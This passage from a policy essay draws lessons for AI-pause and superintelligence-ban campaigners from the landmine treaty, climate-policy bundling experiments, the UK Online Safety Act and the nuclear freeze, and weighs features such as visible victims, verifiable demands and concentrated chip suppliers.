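As well as making the humanitarian case, the campaigners were winning the military argument. *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, examined conflicts since 1940 and concluded that mines had little or no effect on who won. Senior commanders from several countries endorsed this conclusion in February 1996. A government finds it much easier to give up a weapon for humanitarian reasons if its generals don't need it.

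The end of the Cold War also helped the campaign against landmines. Aid workers could enter countries they hadn't been able to reach before, and a Canadian diplomat recalled that arms negotiators had little else to do. Rutherford replies that this doesn't explain why governments took up mines and not child soldiers. That is a good reason to think the campaigners made a difference, but it doesn't show how much their choice of argument contributed, because they also had money, famous supporters and Canada's help. Rutherford also has a personal stake in the issue, having lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and co-founded a network of survivors.

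He admits the campaign made mistakes. Campaigners and officials often said there were 10 million mines in Afghanistan, which would have required Soviet troops to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. An early estimate for the Gulf War was 9 million, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Journalists repeated such numbers without checking them, yet the errors didn't discredit the campaign. Anyone who doubted the number of mines could still visit Cambodia, where a 1991 study had counted more than 30,000 amputees. Campaigners against superintelligence have no such evidence to point to if one of their forecasts is wrong.

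Some governments have since revived the military argument for mines. Tollefsen and Evans, in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, report that five countries have submitted withdrawals from the treaty, citing national security. All five (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) border Russia, which invaded Ukraine in 2022. Their governments still knew what mines do to civilians, but they had become more afraid of an invasion.

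The landmine treaty could be worthwhile without the major powers because Mozambique's farmers are safer when their country gives up mines, even if China keeps its own. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban on superintelligence that China ignores might save nobody. This is the most important difference between mines and superintelligence, and it counts against building a campaign on extinction alone.

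### Climate policy with jobs and housing attached

Some American climate campaigners have tried to win supporters by adding other policies to their climate proposals. The Green New Deal, which progressives in Congress proposed in 2019, combined clean energy with jobs, housing and health care. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this idea on 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019.

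The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which each person saw three pairs of randomly assembled climate packages and picked one from each pair. The packages varied in their social programme, economic programme, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and political sponsors. Because the combinations were random, the researchers could estimate how much each item changed a package's chance of being chosen.

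| Item in the package | Change in the chance of being chosen | Effect by party |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 points | Democrats more favourable, no clear loss of Republicans |
| Affordable housing | +11 | Republicans indifferent |
| Unionised clean energy jobs | +10 | Democrats more favourable, no clear loss of Republicans |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | Republicans indifferent |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Democrats up, Republicans down |
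| Government health insurance | +7 | Democrats up, Republicans down |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | Democrats more favourable, no clear loss of Republicans |
| Energy bills up $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 | Similar in both parties |
| Energy bills up $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Similar in both parties |

The cost to households had the largest effect. In a second experiment with the same people, a promise to close coal plants by 2030 made Democrats about 9 points more likely to choose a package and Republicans about 9 points less likely. A requirement to eliminate petrol cars reduced support in both parties.

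This experiment bundled policies rather than reasons. Someone who prefers a climate package that includes affordable housing may just want the housing, and she hasn't heard a new argument about the climate. AI campaigners can therefore learn something from the results about combining policies, but very little about whether to offer people several optional reasons for one demand.

They also don't show that a job guarantee would bring 12% more people to support a climate law. Respondents had to pick one package from each pair, so someone who opposed all climate policy may have picked the one with the job guarantee as the lesser evil.

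#### A less favourable result

Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, avoided this problem by asking people how strongly they supported each policy. They randomly divided 2,521 Americans into five groups. One group rated four climate policies alone. The other four groups rated the same policies with something added, and none of the additions increased support.

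Infrastructure and economic redistribution made almost no difference to support for the package. Measures on racial and gender equality lowered support by 5 points on a 100-point scale, because conservatives liked the package less and liberals didn't like it more. A pause in new environmental regulations, which the researchers had expected to attract conservatives, lowered support by 8 points. Conservatives' support hardly changed, so the two sides moved closer together only because fewer liberals were in favour.

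The two studies only partly conflict, because they tested different additions. Marshall and colleagues' redistribution group included tax rises and monthly cash payments, which Bergquist and colleagues didn't test. But a campaigner who wants to know whether an addition will win over opponents of her policy should give more weight to Marshall and colleagues, because they asked about support directly. Their result suggests that adding pre-emption of state laws to AI regulation could lose progressive voters without gaining many conservative ones, though it might still win the votes of particular senators.

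Democrats passed a large climate law in 2022, in a bill that also lowered drug prices. They combined the two more because of Senate rules than public opinion, since a budget bill needs only a simple majority. No Republican voted for it, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of its clean energy tax credits.

Advocates who blame corporate power for AI's harms are the most likely to want a package like the Green New Deal, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium is already close to one. But clean energy projects create jobs for electricians, so climate policy itself provides some of the package's benefits. Slowing AI would instead cancel some construction jobs and leave smaller gains to share. The popular parts of an AI package would therefore need other funding, and Bergquist and colleagues found that people dislike paying.

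### The Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. In January 2019 her father, Ian Russell, said publicly that Instagram had helped kill her. People began to ask why the platform had recommended such material to a child, as well as who had posted it.

That April the British government proposed a legal "duty of care" for online platforms, enforced by a regulator. It published a draft bill in 2021. In September 2022 a coroner concluded that the negative effects of online content had contributed to Molly's death, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later. By then the law covered terrorism, fraud, pornography and child abuse images as well as self-harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

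The Russells' story made it very hard for any party to oppose the law outright. But the government had published a strategy on internet safety a month before Molly died, and child-safety charities had been campaigning for years. This fits Waging Nonviolence's claim that shocking events usually amplify a movement that already exists. In 2018, Lorna Woods, a law professor, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, worked out the duty of care as a way to cover many harms at once. Without such a plan, ministers might have passed a narrow law on images of self-harm.

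The bill's breadth also made it vulnerable. In November 2022 ministers removed the duties concerning material that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics in their own party said the duties threatened free speech. They kept the duties to protect children. The exemptions that Republican senators offered in 2025 also protected children more than other groups.

#### The backlash

Most people first noticed the UK's Online Safety Act in July 2025, when websites had to start checking users' ages before showing them pornography or material about self-harm. Many used a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the checks. More than half a million people signed a petition for repeal, the foundation that runs Wikipedia took the government to court, and Reform UK called the law censorship.

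The government refused to repeal the Act and spent 2026 making it stricter. It introduced a rule requiring platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours. After people used Grok to make sexualised images, it extended the Act to AI chatbots. In March it took the power to restrict children's access to whole categories of online services. Ministers can add new priority offences without a new Act of Parliament, so each addition takes much less effort than the original law did.

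This is the best example so far of a campaign about particular harms leading to broad regulation. The Act reaches well beyond the kind of online content linked to Molly Russell's death, but it covers what people see and do online, not how companies train AI.

The time this strategy takes is a reason not to repeat it with AI. The duties to protect children took effect nearly eight years after Molly's death, and Instagram was still much the same kind of product by then. Over the same period, language models went from barely writing a coherent paragraph to writing working software. California moved much faster with SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, but that law covers far less. Legislators who deal with one AI harm at a time could easily end up regulating systems that companies stopped selling years earlier.

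### Which features carry over to AI

| Issue | Visible victims | A demand outsiders can check | Few suppliers | International rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Mostly, with satellites | Yes, two governments owned nearly all of them | Severe |
| Landmines | Thousands every year | Partly, since use is easier to see than stockpiles | No, mines are cheap and simple | Mild for most of those who signed |
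| Carbon emissions | Many, though it is hard to link one death to emissions | Mostly | No | Considerable |
| Social media | Yes | Partly, if companies open their records | A few large platforms and many small ones | Slight |
| Advanced AI | Yes for chatbots and biased software, none for extinction | Yes for large training runs, hardly for "no superintelligence" | Yes | Severe |

The small number of suppliers is AI campaigners' biggest advantage. An insurgent can make a landmine in a shed, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that print them. Governments that wanted to limit AI training could begin with a few factories. The drawback is that, unlike the makers of landmines, AI's suppliers are among the richest companies in the world.

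Campaigners can choose a demand that is easier to check. Inspectors could enforce a limit on the size of training runs about as well as a freeze on missiles, because they can count the chips in a data centre and measure how much electricity it uses. They can't tell from outside whether anyone there is close to superintelligence. The limit would need regular updates, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same number of chips.

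The lack of victims is harder to fix. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, modelled itself partly on the landmine campaign and wanted to ban autonomous weapons before armies used them widely. It had no obvious group of victims, its argument was too complicated for a slogan, and no government was willing to lead as Canada had on landmines. It won no treaty in its first ten years. Campaigners who warn of extinction have similar problems, although Britain could take the lead if Prime Minister Burnham came to support a ban.

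Rival countries can still reach an agreement. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear disarmament and concluded that such campaigns need uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, plenty of resources and strong partners to succeed. AI campaigners have the uncertainty about policy, since governments are still deciding how to treat the most powerful models. They have fewer partners inside the US and Chinese governments, which matter most.

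Forsberg dealt with the rivalry by asking the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together. This answered the objection that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union free to build more missiles, though her opponents still argued that it would lock in a Soviet lead. Campaigners for an AI pause could answer the objection about China in the same way, but asking for a joint pause would also give each government an excuse to wait for the other.
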